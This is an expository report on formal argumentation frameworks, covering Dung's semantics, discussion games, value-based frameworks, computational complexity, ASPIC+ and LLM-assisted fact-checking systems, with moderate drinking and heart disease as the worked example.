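# Formal argumentation and AI-generated arguments as aids to reasoning about contested claims

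## What an argumentation framework is and how it yields verdicts

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence research that represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, the arrows show which argument counts against which, and a fixed rule computes from the graph which arguments a reasonable person could hold. The field took shape in the 1990s from work on reasoning with exceptions and conflicting information, and several early contributors came from the study of legal reasoning. For most of the field's history, people wrote the arguments by hand. Since about 2024, researchers have used language models to write the arguments and often to score them, while an ordinary algorithm still computes the verdict. They hope to build a system that takes a disputed claim, sets out the case on each side and reaches a conclusion that anyone can check. Whether that hope is reasonable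 depends on whether a graph can represent a real dispute accurately, whether any one rule for evaluating graphs is correct, whether the computed verdicts are true more often than those reached by other methods, and whether people can follow the reasoning well enough to correct it.

### Contested claims and the trouble with deduction

People contest claims for different reasons, and most of those reasons apply to the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart. The evidence is incomplete. *Alcohol Use and Cardiovascular Disease* (Piano, Marcus et al., 2025), a statement for the American Heart Association, calls for more randomised trials because most of the research only observes people who chose how much to drink. The evidence also conflicts. *A burden of proof study on alcohol consumption and ischemic heart disease* (Carr, Bryazka et al., 2024) pooled 95 cohort studies, which follow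 groups of people over time, and 27 case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease. In these studies, moderate drinkers had less heart disease than non-drinkers, but genetic studies, which were pooled separately, showed no difference.

What a doctor should advise about drinking also depends on values. Carr and colleagues note that even low consumption raises the risk of some cancers, so resolving the question about the heart would not settle the advice. Two people who agree on every number may still weigh a cancer against a heart attack differently, or either against the pleasure of a glass of wine. Official advice varies accordingly. The World Health Organization holds that no level of drinking is safe, while the American dietary guidelines for 2020 to 2025 avoid definitive claims about low levels.

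Ordinary deductive logic is no use to someone with two studies that disagree, because every statement follows from contradictory premises. For example, the premises might include both "drinking protects the heart" and "drinking does not protect the heart." From the first, it follows that either drinking protects the heart or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out the first option, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other statement.

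Deduction also has a property that logicians call monotony, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more premises. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. In the stock example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, and the logics that model it are non-monotonic. Unlike deduction, they don't guarantee that true premises lead only to true conclusions. They are meant to yield conclusions that hold plausibly, or probably, or in the typical case.

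### Arguments and attacks

The standard form of the theory comes from Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and an imaginary quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments cannot negotiate because the second's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the first's government does not recognise the second's either. Each argument now counts against the other, so neither speaker has won. Then the first adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won.

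Dung defines an argumentation framework (AF) as a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of them. If (X, Y) is in *attacks*, then X attacks Y. The quarrel has three arguments and three attacks: the two complaints about recognition attack each other, and the charge of terrorism attacks the second speaker's complaint. The framework does not record what the arguments say, how anyone built them, why one attacks another or how strong they are, and much later research adds back some of what Dung left out. Formal work on argument existed before 1995, but many introductions now begin with Dung's definition, according to the *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*.

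In practice, the AF is part of a longer process. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) divides this process into three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, computing which arguments to accept, and identifying the resulting conclusions. The definitions that follow belong to the second step. The rule that determines which arguments to accept is called a semantics, a slightly misleading name, since it does not concern what the arguments mean.

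The dispute about alcohol can serve as an example if one cuts it down to five arguments.

- **A**: Moderate drinkers have less heart disease than abstainers, so moderate drinking protects the heart.
- **B**: The abstainers include people who stopped drinking because they were ill.
- **C**: The difference remains when researchers leave former drinkers out.
- **D**: Genetic studies find no protection.
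- **E**: The genetic variants in those studies may affect the heart by other routes.

B attacks A, C attacks B, D attacks A, and D and E attack each other.

All five have some basis in the medical literature, but some are better supported than others. For A, Carr and colleagues found the lowest risk at about 23 grams of alcohol a day, roughly one and a half American standard drinks. That risk was 31% below that of non-drinkers, but the uncertainty interval just reached "no effect". Epidemiologists call the people in B "sick quitters", and they do seem to be less healthy. The review *Alcohol consumption, drinking patterns, and ischemic heart disease* cites an analysis of 54 studies in which former drinkers died of heart disease more often than lifetime abstainers, by 54% among women and 25% among men.

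The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) supports C. It compared moderate drinkers only with people who had never drunk, and the moderate drinkers still had a 22% lower risk of heart attack. That figure comes from two studies, and the review committee rated its certainty as low. A study of 1.93 million adults, discussed in the review *Alcohol and the vasculature*, separated former drinkers from people who had never drunk and also found lower cardiovascular risk among moderate drinkers.

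D needs more explanation. Some people inherit gene variants that change how the body handles alcohol, and so tend to drink less. Because these variants are inherited by chance, comparing people with and without them resembles a randomised trial, a method called Mendelian randomization. When Carr and colleagues pooled such studies, they got a relative risk of exactly 1.00, meaning no difference. But the interval around it was wide. At 10 grams a day it ran from 0.62 to 1.61, which leaves room for a sizeable benefit or harm. The review *Alcohol Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* adds that most such studies assume a straight-line relation between drinking and disease, and a straight line cannot show a benefit confined to moderate amounts.

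The genetic method also assumes that the variants affect the heart only through drinking, and E is an objection to this assumption. Piano and colleagues list pleiotropy, where one gene has several effects, among the biases that remain in genetic studies. *Effect of ALDH2 rs671 and ADH1B rs1229984 polymorphisms on habitual alcohol use* reports that two of the genes in question, ADH1B and ALDH2, also help clear toxic aldehydes that the body itself produces, a process relevant to cardiovascular health. But it also reports that one ADH1B variant is associated with gout only among people who drink, which suggests that alcohol is the route. Finding the same pattern for the heart would support D.

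So D relies on an assumption that E denies, and nobody can consistently accept both. The graph records this conflict as a pair of arrows, one in each direction, and that choice matters a good deal. A different modeller might draw only the arrow from E to D, because E objects to a premise of D and D contains no reply.

### Which arguments can stand together

Dung's definitions start with a weak requirement and build up to stronger ones. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. In the alcohol graph, {A, C, E} is conflict-free but {A, B} is not. Thirteen sets in the graph are conflict-free, including the empty set, but some of them are poor positions to hold. In {B, D}, for instance, B is attacked by C, and neither B nor D attacks C.

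A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y. (Dung calls X "acceptable with respect to" S.) A has two attackers, B and D. C attacks B and E attacks D, so the set {C, E} defends A, but {C} alone does not. Every set defends an argument that has no attackers.

A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Seven of the thirteen conflict-free sets are admissible: the empty set, {C}, {D}, {E}, {C, D}, {C, E} and {A, C, E}. {D} and {E} are admissible because D and E each attack their only attacker. No admissible set contains B, because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. A appears only with both C and E.

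The rest of the theory uses one function. The characteristic function *F* takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

*F*(S) = {X in *AR* : S defends X}

If S grows, *F*(S) can grow but never shrink, because extra members can only supply extra defences. It follows that *F* has a smallest fixed point, a smallest set that *F* returns unchanged. This set is the grounded extension, where "extension" means a set of arguments that a semantics allows a person to accept together. In a finite graph anyone can find it by starting with nothing and applying *F* until the result stops changing. For the alcohol graph this takes two lines:

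*F*(∅) = {C}

*F*({C}) = {C}

In the first line, the empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments without attackers, and C is the only one. In the second, C defends A against B but not against D, which also attacks A. D and E attack each other, and C attacks neither, so it defends neither. The second line adds no new argument, so the process stops and the grounded extension is {C}. The same result can be recorded by labelling C "in", B "out" (an argument that is in attacks it) and A, D and E "undecided". Dung's quarrel takes one more step. The charge of terrorism has no attacker, so it enters first. It then defends the first speaker's opening complaint, which enters second.

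The grounded extension is the most cautious of several that Dung defined. The others relax the caution in different ways.

| Extension | Condition | In the alcohol graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | conflict-free, and contains exactly the arguments it defends: *F*(S) = S | {C}, {C, D}, {A, C, E} |
| Grounded | the smallest complete extension | {C} |
| Preferred | an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | {C, D}, {A, C, E} |
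| Stable | conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside it | {C, D}, {A, C, E} |

The set {C, E} is admissible but not complete. It defends A but does not include it, so *F*({C, E}) = {A, C, E}. Each of the stable extensions, {C, D} and {A, C, E}, attacks every argument outside it. In {C, D}, C attacks B, and D attacks both A and E. In {A, C, E}, C attacks B, and E attacks D.

Each of the two preferred extensions is a position that a cardiologist might hold. One who accepts {C, D} grants that sick quitters do not explain the difference between drinkers and abstainers, but trusts the genetic studies and concludes that some other flaw must explain it. One who accepts {A, C, E} distrusts the genetic studies and believes that the protective effect is real. Each can answer every objection in the graph. The same pattern appears in the "Nixon diamond", an old puzzle that Dung recast as an AF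 with two arguments. One argument is that Nixon was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and so presumably not. The two arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and the grounded extension is empty.

When there are several extensions, a verdict on a single argument needs one more convention. Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to be in every extension, and credulous acceptance requires it to be in at least one. With the preferred extensions of the alcohol graph, A, C, D and E pass the credulous test, only C passes the sceptical test, and B fails both. A reasonable person may therefore hold A, the claim in dispute, but need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes what a rational reasoner is permitted to hold from what such a reasoner must hold. It suggests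 using the credulous test to survey the options before a choice and the sceptical test to decide what to add to one's beliefs. Arguments that each pass the credulous test may still be incompatible. A and D both pass, for example, but no one can accept them together.

In this example the sceptical verdict matches the grounded extension, but the two can differ. Suppose two arguments attack each other, both attack a third, and the third attacks a fourth. Whichever of the first two is accepted, the third is rejected and the fourth is accepted, so the fourth is in both preferred extensions. The grounded extension is nevertheless empty, because every argument has an attacker and the iteration therefore has nothing to start from. Some graphs have no stable extension, such as a graph whose only argument attacks itself, or a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next. By contrast, Dung proved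 that every AF has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension.

Dung conceded that nobody could prove such a theory correct, and argued for it from examples. One was the stable marriage problem, in which a matchmaker must pair men and women so that no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers the attacking match. The stable extensions are then exactly the stable pairings. If any two people may marry, a love triangle can produce a graph with no stable extension. Dung took this as evidence that such a graph may accurately represent a situation with no stable solution, rather than contain a mistake. Dung also showed that several existing non-monotonic logics are special cases of the theory. This makes a good case that the definitions capture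 something general about conflict, though the theory may still fit medical evidence badly.

### How little it takes to change a verdict

Some arguments in the alcohol graph are undecided only because D and E attack each other, forming a loop. Dung proved that a finite graph without loops has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so for such graphs the choice among these four rules makes no difference. Removing the arrow from D to E, as the second modeller proposed, leaves E with no attacker. The iteration then runs *F*(∅) = {C, E}, followed by *F*({C, E}) = {A, C, E}, and every rule in the table accepts A. Removing the arrow from E to D instead makes the grounded extension {C, D}, and A is rejected. The verdict on A can therefore change with the removal of a single arrow, and informed people could disagree about whether that arrow belongs in the graph.

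A new argument can also change the verdicts. Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data*, cite studies suggesting that between 33% and 67% of self-described lifetime abstainers are former drinkers. If so, a researcher who excludes the admitted former drinkers has not removed the sick quitters. Call this argument G and let it attack C. The iteration now gives *F*(∅) = {G}, then *F*({G}) = {B, G}, and stops there. G defeats C, which was B's only attacker, so B is accepted and A is rejected, whatever happens between D and E. C, previously the only argument in every extension, is now in none. New information has overturned a conclusion that looked secure, which is the non-monotonic behaviour that deduction lacks.

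The medical data behind G changed less sharply than the graph did. Srivatsa and colleagues followed a cohort of more than 6,000 Americans and analysed the same people in several ways. Moderate drinkers had 43% fewer heart attacks than all non-drinkers and 47% fewer than self-described lifetime abstainers, as we would expect if C were true. The team then made occasional drinkers the comparison group and put former drinkers back into the categories that matched their old habits. Moderate drinkers now had 36% fewer heart attacks than occasional drinkers, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, while light drinkers had 46% more. A cardiologist would see a weaker case for protection and a new worry about light drinking. An AF can represent the weaker case only as a defeat or as no change, because attacks in Dung's theory have no degrees. This is one reason later systems give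 arguments numerical strengths.

### What "trustworthy" can mean

Trustworthiness covers several properties, and a system that computes its verdicts by algorithm from an explicit graph may have only some of them.

Repeatability is the easiest property to secure, because a semantics is a mathematical function and so always gives the same verdict for the same graph. Baroni and colleagues describe a stronger property, language independence, which means that graphs with the same pattern of attacks get the same outcome, whatever the content of their arguments. Every semantics they know of has this property. These guarantees apply only once the graph exists. A language model that writes the arguments afresh may produce a different graph each time it is given the same question.

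An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the output. Baroni and colleagues treat something close to this as a basic principle. They hold that whenever a person accepts or rejects an argument, an explanation should be available in terms of the status of the arguments connected to it. In the alcohol graph, A is undecided because D attacks it and also attacks the only argument that replies to D. This explanation is faithful to how the graph produces the verdict, but it doesn't explain why whoever built the graph included D or drew those arrows.

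A verdict is contestable if a person can challenge part of the reasoning and change the outcome in a predictable way. Anyone who knows the rule can work out beforehand that A will no longer be accepted if G is added, and that another objection to B would change nothing because C already defeats B. A verdict is robust if small errors do not overturn it. The verdict in the alcohol graph is not very robust, because it depends on one doubtful arrow. These two properties are in some tension, because if a user can correct a verdict by adding one good argument, a language model can also spoil it by adding a bad one.

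Most people want a verdict on a factual question to be accurate, meaning that it tends to be true. A repeatable verdict need not be accurate. If we replaced the text of C with a plain falsehood, such as "former drinkers never fall ill", and kept the same arrows, the grounded extension would still be {C}, and the algorithm would return it every time. Similarly, the charge of terrorism in Dung's quarrel wins because the conversation ended before anyone answered it, whether or not the charge was true. The definitions guarantee that an accepted set can meet the objections in the graph, but whether its members are true depends on which arguments and arrows someone put there and which objections nobody thought to raise.

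## The view that defensibility against objections is the right test

On this view, a claim deserves acceptance if and only if each objection to it has an answer that survives further objections. An argument can survive every objection in a graph and still be false. But people can check whether it survives, whereas they can't settle a contested claim by simply comparing it with the facts. If the facts were that plain, people would have stopped contesting the claim.

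Under the "when" half of the test, a critic who doubts a claim has to produce an argument against it, which other people can then attack. The number of objections makes no difference, since one good argument can defeat twenty of them. Under the "only when" half, whoever makes the claim has to answer the objections to it. Peer review works roughly like this, at least in principle, since even an eminent scientist has to answer the referees.

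A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it. A person may think that a supreme court decided a case wrongly and still accept the ruling. If acceptance is a public status of this kind, it makes sense that it should depend on the arguments offered so far and end when someone raises a better objection.

The retrospective also shows how even-handed the test is, using three debates that have the same graph: vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice between two drugs. In the vaccination debate, the argument that vaccines save lives and the argument that they cause serious side effects attack each other. The side-effects argument relies on independent sources. Major medical organisations call those sources unreliable, which attacks the side-effects argument, and the sources call the organisations unreliable because of conflicts of interest.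 Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

That looks too even-handed for vaccines, because the independent sources have blocked the medical organisations just by contradicting them. A defender of the test can reply that the graph leaves out any reason to trust one side more. If the modeller has such a reason and deletes the arrow from the independent sources' complaint to the organisations' one, the grounded extension contains the organisations' complaint and the case for vaccination. Much of the work in this tradition concerns when a modeller may delete an arrow.

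Another argument for this test is that it makes the loss of a conclusion easier to trace. Caminada and Giacomin (2014), in *Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference*, point out that only one step of the process, the evaluation of the graph, can remove a conclusion. New information can only add to the arguments that someone could construct, and accepting more arguments can only add to the accepted conclusions. So when a conclusion disappears, a user knows that some argument has lost its defence. They think this makes the approach suitable where people need to have the reasoning explained and to verify it.

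### Which verdicts always exist

The grounded extension always exists because each round of the iteration can only add arguments, and a finite graph has a limited number to add. It is unique because the iteration involves no choices.

A preferred extension also always exists, but for a different reason. The empty set is admissible in every graph because it contains no conflict and has no members to defend. In a finite graph, one can expand it into larger admissible sets until no further expansion is possible. This time there are choices along the way, which may lead to different preferred extensions.

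Stable extensions are not guaranteed to exist. Suppose witness X testifies that Y is unreliable, Y that Z is unreliable, and Z that X is unreliable, so X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. Any two of them conflict, so the only conflict-free sets are the empty set, {X}, {Y} and {Z}. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it. The empty set attacks nothing, {X} does not attack Z, {Y} does not attack X, and {Z} does not attack Y, so the graph has no stable extension.

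{X} is not admissible either, because Z attacks X and X does not attack Z. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, which makes it both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension. Baroni and colleagues get the same result with labels, since the only admissible labelling of this graph marks all three arguments undecided.

A single ring of this kind can leave a whole graph without a stable extension. If the three witnesses are added to the alcohol graph of the previous section, with no arrows between them and the medical arguments, both stable extensions disappear, although nobody has learned anything about alcohol. The grounded extension is still {C}, and the preferred extensions are still {C, D} and {A, C, E}. Someone who wants a system to keep working when one part of a dispute is muddled therefore has good reason to avoid the stable rule.

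*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for AI agents that do science. It uses grounded semantics by default because that semantics is cautious and always returns a single answer that a computer can find quickly. Claims that rest only on loops of mutual attack stay undecided, and the system reports them as contested.

### The dispute as a game

A computer can easily run the iteration that produces a grounded extension, but the process does not look much like an argument between people. Researchers have therefore recast the main semantics as discussion games, and Caminada and Giacomin cite such games for grounded, preferred and stable semantics. A common game for grounded semantics has two players, a proponent and an opponent, and four rules.

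1. The proponent opens with the argument at issue.
2. The players take turns, and each must attack the argument that the other has just played.
3. The proponent may not use the same argument twice in one line of play. The opponent may.
4. A player who has no legal move loses.

Winning one game proves little, since the opponent may have played badly. The proponent needs a winning strategy, which is a plan that answers every attack the opponent could choose and always ends with the opponent having no attacks left.

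In the version of the alcohol graph where E attacks D but D does not attack E, the proponent opens with A, that moderate drinking protects the heart. If the opponent plays B, about sick quitters, the proponent answers with C, that the difference remains when former drinkers are excluded. If the opponent plays D, the genetic studies, the proponent answers with E, that the genes may affect the heart by other routes. Nothing attacks C or E in this version, so the opponent has no reply to either. These two answers are the proponent's whole strategy.

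In the original graph, D also attacks E. The proponent plays A, the opponent D, the proponent E, and the opponent D again. The only reply to D is E, which the proponent has already used, so the proponent loses and A is not in the grounded extension. The ban on repetition stops the proponent from defending a claim in a circle.

In a finite graph, the game and the iteration always agree. The proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension. Suppose first that the argument entered the extension in round 5. Then each of its attackers has a counterattacker that entered by round 4. The proponent plays that counterattacker, answers the next attack with an argument that entered by round 3, and so on. Because each reply entered in an earlier round than the last, the proponent never repeats an argument, and play must end when the opponent has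 no move left.

Now suppose the proponent has a winning strategy. The last argument in each line has no attackers, or the opponent would have played one, so it is in the grounded extension. We can then work back up the line. Each earlier argument of the proponent's is also in the extension, because every attacker has a reply already in the extension.

A winning strategy is therefore a proof that the argument passes the test. A person can check it without understanding fixed points, by confirming that each reply attacks the move before it, that the plan covers every attack in the graph, and that every line of play ends. A reader who disagrees can identify exactly where. For example, someone who believes that many self-described lifetime abstainers are former drinkers can play that argument, G, against C, and the proponent has no reply.

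In a large graph the full strategy can become unwieldy, because the same sub-dispute may come up in many lines. A shorter record that serves the same purpose lists each accepted argument with the round in which it entered. A reader can then check that every attacker of an argument from round *n* is attacked by an argument from an earlier round. In the example, C and E enter in round 1 and A in round 2. The list has at most one entry per argument.

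### When the disagreement is about values

So far, an attack either has an answer or it doesn't, and everyone should agree which. That seems wrong for many moral and political disputes, where each side may fully understand the other's objection but find it less important. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* addresses this by including the value that each argument promotes or protects, which Dung left out.

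*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) defines a value-based argumentation framework as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a set of values, and a function *val* that assigns one value to each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack from *x* on *y* fails for an audience that ranks *val*(*y*) above *val*(*x*), and otherwise it succeeds. Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary AF, called the defeat graph, which one can evaluate with any of Dung's rules.

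*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) adds the condition that no loop of attacks may consist entirely of arguments with the same value. This ensures that an audience with a strict ranking of all the values gets exactly one verdict. A successful attack never runs from a lower value to a higher one, so successful attacks can form a loop only if every argument in it has the same value. The condition forbids such loops, so the defeat graph has no loops at all. Dung proved that all his rules give the same single extension for a graph without loops.

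Bench-Capon's best-known example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. To save his life, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and takes some of her insulin. The dispute centers on a chain of four arguments.

- **H1** (life): Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save a life.
- **H2** (property): Hal was wrong, because he infringed Carla's property rights.
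- **H3** (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- **H4** (life): Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could have taken the insulin even if he had no money, and his right to it cannot depend on paying.

H2 attacks H1, H3 attacks H2, and H4 attacks H3. Two audiences are possible.

| | Life ranks above property | Property ranks above life |
|---|---|---|
| H2 attacks H1 | fails | succeeds |
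| H3 attacks H2 | succeeds | succeeds |
| H4 attacks H3 | succeeds | fails |
| Accepted arguments | H1, H2, H4 | H1, H3, H4 |

For the audience that puts life first, H4 defeats H3, so the offer of compensation no longer answers H2. This audience accepts that Hal infringed Carla's rights, but the infringement is not enough to defeat H1. For the audience that puts property first, H2 would defeat H1 if unanswered, but H4 is too weak to defeat H3, so the offer of compensation answers H2 and H1 survives.

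Both audiences conclude that Hal was justified, but they disagree about whether paying Carla is what justifies him. An argument is objectively acceptable if it is in the extension for every audience that strictly ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if it is in the extension for at least one. H1 and H4 are objectively acceptable, while H2 and H3 are only subjectively acceptable. According to Bench-Capon, the paper's key result is that some arguments may compel acceptance however people rank the values. This is an attractive answer to anyone who thinks people can't reason any further once their values conflict.

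"Objectively" is a strong word for this agreement, though. If an audience doesn't rank life and property at all, every attack succeeds, and the iteration gives {H4}, then {H2, H4}, and stops. H1, which both strict audiences accept, is now rejected. H4 defeats the argument that the property-first audience relied on to defend H1, and H2 defeats H1, which it could not do for the life-first audience. So the agreement about Hal leaves out people who think that life and property both matter but have no fixed order for them, which is a fairly common view.

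Rankings also have no effect on attacks between arguments that share a value. Suppose somebody objects that taking the insulin put Carla's own life in danger. This objection and H1 both appeal to the value of life, so the objection defeats H1 for both audiences. To restore H1, Hal's side needs a fact, such as that Carla had plenty of insulin.

Ranking arguments by value causes a further difficulty when the dispute is about facts. Suppose Hal's lawyer says, in defence of property, that Hal left money on Carla's table, and someone arguing for life replies that the table was bare. An audience that ranks property above life may dismiss the reply because it was made in defence of the lower value, although values have no bearing on whether there was money on the table. Ranking factual arguments above every value fixes this case, but somebody then has to decide which arguments are factual, and many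 mix facts with values. Caminada and Giacomin report a more general form of this criticism, that one cannot model preferences properly without showing how the arguments are built and exactly what each attack targets.

### How hard the questions are to compute

The choice of semantics also affects how much computation a verdict takes. The table gives the standard results for deciding whether a given argument in a finite AF is accepted.

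| Semantics | Is it in at least one extension? | Is it in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. *Beyond Natural Language* notes that the grounded iteration needs at most as many rounds as there are arguments. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class, and every known method for solving NP-complete or coNP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Problems in Π₂ᴾ may be harder still. One can show that an argument is not in every preferred extension by giving a preferred extension that lacks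 it, but confirming that this extension is preferred requires showing that no larger admissible set contains it, which is itself hard.

Testing whether an argument is acceptable can take more computation when the result depends on how values are ranked. Ten values have 3,628,800 strict rankings to search, and no known method always avoids a search of this kind. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking (subjective acceptance) is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is accepted under every ranking (objective acceptance) is coNP-complete.

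Worst cases may be rare in practice, and researchers test this in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), which compares programs that solve such problems. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) reports the 2017 round. In one ranking, a solver called ArgSemSAT answered 1,146 of 1,400 problems correctly and timed out on 234. The next-best solver, argmat-sat, answered 1,139 correctly and timed out on 245. Neither gave a wrong answer. The solvers in *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021* (2021) include Fudge, which translates the question into a problem for a general-purpose logic solver, and AFGCN, which only approximates the answer. Approximation is a serious drawback here, because the main reason for leaving the verdict to an algorithm was that it would follow the rule exactly.

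Users who don't trust a solver would like a certificate with each answer, but some answers are easier to certify than others. If a solver finds that an argument is in some preferred extension, it can print an admissible set containing the argument, and anyone can check the set for internal conflicts and unanswered attacks. If it finds that an argument is missing from some stable extension, it can print that extension. The opposite answers are harder to certify, because the solver has to show that no admissible set contains the argument or that no stable extension omits it. Modern logic solvers can record a proof of this for a second program to check, but the proof may be too long for a person to read.

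Speed hardly matters for the disputes in this report, because a laptop can immediately check all 1,024 sets of arguments in a graph of ten arguments. The better reason to prefer grounded semantics is that every positive verdict comes with a proof that a person can follow.

### Choosing evidence for a language model

Fact-checking is a natural place to try the test because search results often contradict one another. Chen, Lv and colleagues presented a recent attempt, ArgCheck, at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026. According to *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), ArgCheck collects evidence about a claim, uses priorities between sources, and computes the grounded extension to find which pieces of evidence to accept. A language model then judges the claim, guided by the accepted evidence.

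The algorithm therefore selects the evidence to rely on, and the language model produces the verdict on the claim. Some division of this kind is hard to avoid. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, observes that argumentation naturally produces a debate structure, whereas a fact-checker has to produce a label such as "true" or "false".

A language model asked to weigh the sources as well might not weigh them by reliability, whereas a fixed priority rule at least works as its designer describes. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave language models artificial problems in which pieces of evidence supported incompatible conclusions. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable.

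Han and colleagues built a similar system, Qlt-Arg, and tested it in some detail. Each retrieved passage counts as one argument. One model classifies pairs of passages as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither, and another gives each passage a credibility score. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and if they tie there is no attack. Because attacks only go from higher to lower credibility, the graph cannot contain a loop. The final language model receives all the passages, their scores and a list of those in the grounded extension.

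One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but according to the text of the same report, vomiting caused the injury. The credibility model scored the text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the headline was excluded. With this information, the language model correctly answered "no", whereas it had answered "yes" when working directly from the retrieved passages.

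Across whole datasets, the gains were small or absent. Han and colleagues compared Qlt-Arg with the same language model answering straight from the passages, using ten passages per question. On CONFACT, a set of questions with conflicting web evidence, accuracy rose from 78.23% to 80.33%. It fell slightly on two other datasets, from 78.00% to 77.89% on AVeriTeC and from 83.00% to 82.00% on DeepFact-Bench. One likely reason is that the formal step usually ruled out no passages. The grounded extension contained all of them in 73% of cases on CONFACT, 82% on AVeriTeC and 94% on DeepFact-Bench.

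Han and colleagues then used Qlt-Arg only where the grounded extension left something out, and let the language model answer the other questions from the passages alone. Accuracy rose to 80.50% on AVeriTeC and 84.00% on DeepFact-Bench, which suggests that the formal step helped when there was a real conflict. But on CONFACT accuracy was 78.40%, and most of the earlier gain disappeared. Nearly all of that gain had come from questions on which the grounded extension accepted everything, so choosing between passages cannot explain it.

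The credibility scores also seem to have mattered, although they were little use alone. Accuracy on CONFACT was 78.52% with the scores but without the list of accepted passages. With the list but without the scores, it was 76.72%, lower than with neither. The list apparently did not help the model much unless it also had the scores. The attacks do not show how credible each passage is, because a passage that scores 0.62 defeats one that scores 0.61 just as completely as it defeats one that scores 0.10.

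## The view that the inner structure of arguments must be modelled

Han and colleagues' system turned each retrieved passage into a single node, so the graph recorded which passages conflicted but not where or why. Researchers including Henry Prakken and Martin Caminada think such a graph leaves out information that the verdict depends on. They want a system to build each argument from premises and rules and to derive the attacks from those parts, an approach known as structured argumentation.

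An imagined dispute in *Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) shows the appeal of modelling the inner structure of arguments. John has bought a stolen bike, and Mary's side argues that he did not buy it in good faith because he paid only €20. John's side objects that he paid €25. Mary's side concedes the point but replies that €25 is still a reason to doubt his good faith. In a graph of unanalysed arguments, the correction defeats Mary's argument, and someone has to write a new one by hand. If the system has stored a rule that people who pay far too little for a bike are presumably not buying in good faith, it can apply the rule to the corrected price.

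Dung's theory was originally connected to work on the structure of arguments. Prakken points out in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation* (2012) that all the early AI research on argument specified what arguments were made of. Dung reconstructed several systems that did this in part of the 1995 paper, but by 2012 people cited the paper almost exclusively for its abstract graphs. When Prakken first met Dung, Dung advised doing more work on the structure of arguments.

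### How ASPIC+ builds an argument

ASPIC+ is a general framework for structured argumentation that grew out of a European research project called ASPIC. The modeller supplies a knowledge base of premises and a set of rules. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may attack, and others are ordinary premises, which anyone may. The rules also come in two types:

- A strict rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, means that anyone who accepts φ₁ to φₙ must accept ψ, whatever else they learn.
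- A defeasible rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, means that anyone who accepts φ₁ to φₙ must accept ψ unless there is a good reason not to.

Every premise counts as an argument for itself. If some arguments have the conclusions φ₁ to φₙ, and a rule leads from these to ψ, then the arguments and the rule together form a larger argument for ψ. The result is a tree with premises at the leaves. The smaller arguments inside it are its subarguments.

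Some researchers doubt that strict rules exist, because almost any rule has exceptions if one looks hard enough. In *Rationality Postulates*, Caminada (2017) replies with the example of a rule that a given budget will not cover products X, Y and Z together. Someone could steal the products, but people in a work meeting can ignore that exception. On this account, a strict rule is a defeasible rule whose exceptions are outside the scope of the discussion.

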